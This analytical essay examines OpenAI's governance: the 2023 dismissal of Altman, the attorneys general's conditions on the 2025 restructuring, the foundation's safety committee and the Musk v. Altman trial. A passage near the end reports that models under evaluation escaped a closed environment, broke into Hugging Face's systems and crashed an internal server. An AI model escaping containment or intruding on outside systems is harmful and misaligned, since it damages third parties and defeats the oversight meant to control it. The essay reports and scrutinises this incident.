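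OpenAI's investors did not lose much in the end, given the price at which employees sold their shares three months later. The boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's also both lost their fights. Unilever worked around the Ben & Jerry's board, and in 2025 the company that took over the ice cream business imposed term limits that removed the board's chair, a move the former directors are challenging in court. If these boards had held too much practical control, their decisions should have stood. Fried and Reiter's evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a board with enough formal authority to start a fight but too little practical control to win it can leave everyone worse off. They doubt that directors whom investors could replace would have started either fight. That is plausible, but such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive who withheld information from them.

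### A lawful decision handled badly

None of these accounts gives much weight to how the directors carried out the dismissal. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had not realised that removing him would "destabilize" the company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). One of the directors who dismissed Altman has said much the same. This supports the findings, which readers might otherwise suspect of favouring him because OpenAI released them after his return, under a new board.

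In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon thought of an internal safety review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

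This also left the board dependent on two insiders. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", yet by the Monday both had signed the letter demanding his return. The board's decision might have stood if it had secured their support, explained itself to the staff and spoken to Microsoft beforehand. *The OpenAI Governance Crisis*, an analysis from NACD, an American association of company directors, treats this kind of failure as common among young technology companies, which often neglect governance until a sale, a stock market listing or a crisis forces them to address it.

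The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Hearing Altman's side first would have been fairer, but it would also have given him more time to organise. A better explanation might have won over some employees, but it would not have changed what their shares were worth. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the board's failure came from poor handling and how much from a weak position.

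The directors also disagreed about whether they would accept OpenAI's destruction. Sutskever testified that Toner told the executives it would be consistent with the mission, though he thought she had put it more directly. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

That disagreement weakened the board's bargaining position. When almost every employee threatens to resign, directors can hold out only if they are willing to let the business fail. Even without Sutskever, the other three directors had a majority of the four remaining seats and could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they chose to settle. Luciano-Adams reports that Altman's conditions for returning included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, however.

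The directors settled, so nobody knows what would have happened if the three had refused. Nadella testified that he had offered to take in Altman, Brockman and any departing staff to keep OpenAI from collapsing, which suggests that Microsoft did not want a mass move either. Some of the signatories might have stayed under a new chief executive once the threat had failed, or nearly all of them might have left within days.

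## Later tests by attorneys general and a court

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the proposal OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares reportedly worth about $30 billion, but would have no more say than any other minority shareholder. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz objected in Bloomberg Law in 2025 that the conversion would abandon OpenAI's nonprofit purpose without justification. Not For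 Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the charity had no legal power to give up control.

OpenAI dropped this part of the plan on 5 May 2025. The business would still become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

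That is the officials' own account of their success, and others were also pressing OpenAI. But the campaigners who wrote the letter could only ask the officials to act, and Elon Musk's right to sue over the charity's purpose was in doubt. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in Musk's own lawsuit, reports that California's attorney general refused him "relator status" in April 2025. That status would have let him sue in the attorney general's name. Jennings and Bonta clearly could sue, so their claim to have changed OpenAI's mind is believable.

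In November 2023 the directors tried to use their authority and the staff stopped them. A year later OpenAI proposed to give that authority away, and two attorneys general prevented it without going to court. This is good evidence that outsiders could enforce the duty to the mission, although the attorneys general did not insist on keeping the old structure.

### The conditions of October 2025

California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "statement of no objection" the next day. Both officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

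The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone can appoint directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares that only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.

The foundation can remove directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the coalition behind the open letter, points out. Other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They would also struggle to reach two-thirds, because the foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote against the foundation.

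On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they balance the two, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

Under the third main condition, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

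The table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it | Rights of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Where the mission outranks profit | All decisions | None | Safety and security decisions |
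| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general therefore preserved only part of the nonprofit's control, but they made that part easier to police. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and Bonta's office can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. Senior company managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. It is much easier to prove that OpenAI missed a deadline or failed to give notice than that its directors betrayed the mission.

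In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) distinguish two reasons for a charity to control a company. Some charities, such as the foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea, mainly want a steady income for their charitable work, so their businesses can pursue profit much as competitors do. Others want the business itself to serve a social purpose, for example by employing disadvantaged workers or developing a technology responsibly. They write that OpenAI belonged to the second group before 2025 and that the restructuring appears to have moved it toward the first.

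That description fits the foundation's finances, because the foundation now has a large shareholding and has promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI risks. It fits the foundation's safety powers less well. OpenAI now resembles the clothing company Patagonia, which Eldar and Ørberg class as a mixture of the two models. One nonprofit spends Patagonia's profits on environmental causes, and a separate trust manages the company to keep its production sustainable.

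The same directors of OpenAI's foundation who might have to delay a product also look after a fortune that depends on the company's share price. The foundation will receive more shares if that price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way to link the foundation's resources to the company's growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

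### Two boards with mostly the same members

The foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors would be a stronger check if different people sat on the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the restructuring published a year after it, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The nine are Sam Altman, Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Of these, only Altman and D'Angelo were directors when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

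Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Their banks are OpenAI customers. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027.

The two directors who serve only on the foundation's board are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second such director, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control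 of AI to an acceptable level. The foundation's other nine directors also sit on the company's board and can outvote him and Kolter.

If the company's board approved a lobbying campaign against a safety law to protect sales, the nine directors who also sit on the foundation's board could count shareholders' returns in its favour. They would then have to consider, as foundation directors, whether they should keep their own seats on the company's board. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

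Nonprofit directors who also sit on the company's board should hear more about the business than the directors of 2023 did. Overlapping membership also makes a public fight between the two boards less likely, although Fried and Reiter think the risk they saw in 2023 persists.

In November 2026, Ellen Aprill, who had defended the old board in 2024, thought the settlement protected the mission better than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance when it has to publish so little.

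OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the new arrangement as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen disagreed when the attorneys general approved it, saying that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but failed. Since then, the safety committee has been the best place to look for such evidence.

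### What the safety committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up releases many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the clearest public sign that the nonprofit can slow the business down.

Kolter's testimony about the delays is still thin evidence. He was a defence witness in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He had also been a director since August 2024, so the delays may have come before the attorneys general set their conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's first months under the new terms, notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted. A delay of a few days that did the company no harm would be little evidence of what would happen if a delay threatened a major launch.

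A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was evaluating had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the review, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

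OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because the attack took place during testing. The committee may also review how OpenAI develops its models, but it can't do that well without knowing what is happening inside the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. The 2023 directors had a similar problem.

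Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), her report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust to protect its mission. She finds that all three still "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She points to the cost of AI, which keeps the companies dependent on investors.

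Her conclusion supports Tallarita's argument about capital. If three different structures lead to similar behaviour, the structures may not matter much. But the three companies also compete, which could make them behave alike even if their boards had different aims. The comparison cannot show what OpenAI would have done without its nonprofit. The delays Kolter described might be exceptions to Lévesque's rule, depending on what they cost the company.

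### The expert witnesses in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit gave a court a chance to examine the nonprofit's conduct directly. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, claimed that Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo past transactions where necessary, and make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in Oakland with an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her.

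David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practices in several important ways, Piedmont Exedra reported. One was how the board treated its chief executive. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

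The expert's opinions depended on the accuracy of the facts Molo gave him. An expert of this kind tells the jury what follows if certain facts are true, and the jury decides whether they are. The GPT-4 Turbo example was open to doubt because even Sutskever had not known whether the review took place.

Schizer also criticised two deals with Microsoft, its $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring that changed its stake. He said the nonprofit gave up significant value in both without properly assessing what it received in return. A board that does not check the price of a deal is hardly acting as an independent party. If he was right about the investment, the board was already failing to use its powers months before Altman's dismissal.

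OpenAI called two law professors to answer Schizer. John Coates of Harvard said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions without any quantitative analysis, according to the Californian news site Local News Matters. Coates told the jury that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion. When one of Microsoft's lawyers pressed Schizer on that fortune, he replied that the charity could have had more if its board had done its job. The size of the fortune can't settle that disagreement, because nobody knows what a tougher board would have obtained, and it doesn't show who was making the decisions.

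Daniel Hemel of New York University looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its business. He added that a subsidiary can be much larger than its parent, citing Hershey, a $30 billion company whose trust runs a school for disadvantaged children.

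The 92% figure shows that charities commonly own businesses, which Musk's side did not dispute. Molo told the jury that Musk had not opposed a subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. Hemel's comparison of control is more relevant, but it concerns formal authority. A university that owns a bookshop may have few special rights over it and still always get its way, because it can easily replace the manager. OpenAI's board had unusually wide rights in 2023 but could not keep its chief executive out for a week. To compare practical control, Hemel would have needed cases in which a charity and its subsidiary disagreed, and a record of which prevailed.

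Hershey is also a poor comparison because its trust, in Eldar and Ørberg's terms, looks like an owner that wants income. The school needs money from the chocolate business but does not depend on how the company makes chocolate, so it can manage with modest control. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to influence how the company developed AI, so it could have more control than Hershey's trust and still not have enough.

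Each side had hired its own experts. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. The experts could still be right, but each was answering questions that one side's lawyers had chosen. They also mainly discussed what charities usually do, which doesn't establish whether a particular charity has obeyed the law or served its mission.

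### A verdict on the time limit

On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had two to three years to sue, depending on the claim, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day.

OpenAI's lawyers had argued in closing that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that two attorneys general were supervising it. Because the claims were out of time, the court did not rule on that argument or decide whether the board had real control, whether anyone had breached a charitable trust or whether the Microsoft deals were fair. Musk said he would appeal. To revive the case, he would first have to overturn the ruling on the time limit, so even a successful appeal might leave the question of control for another trial.
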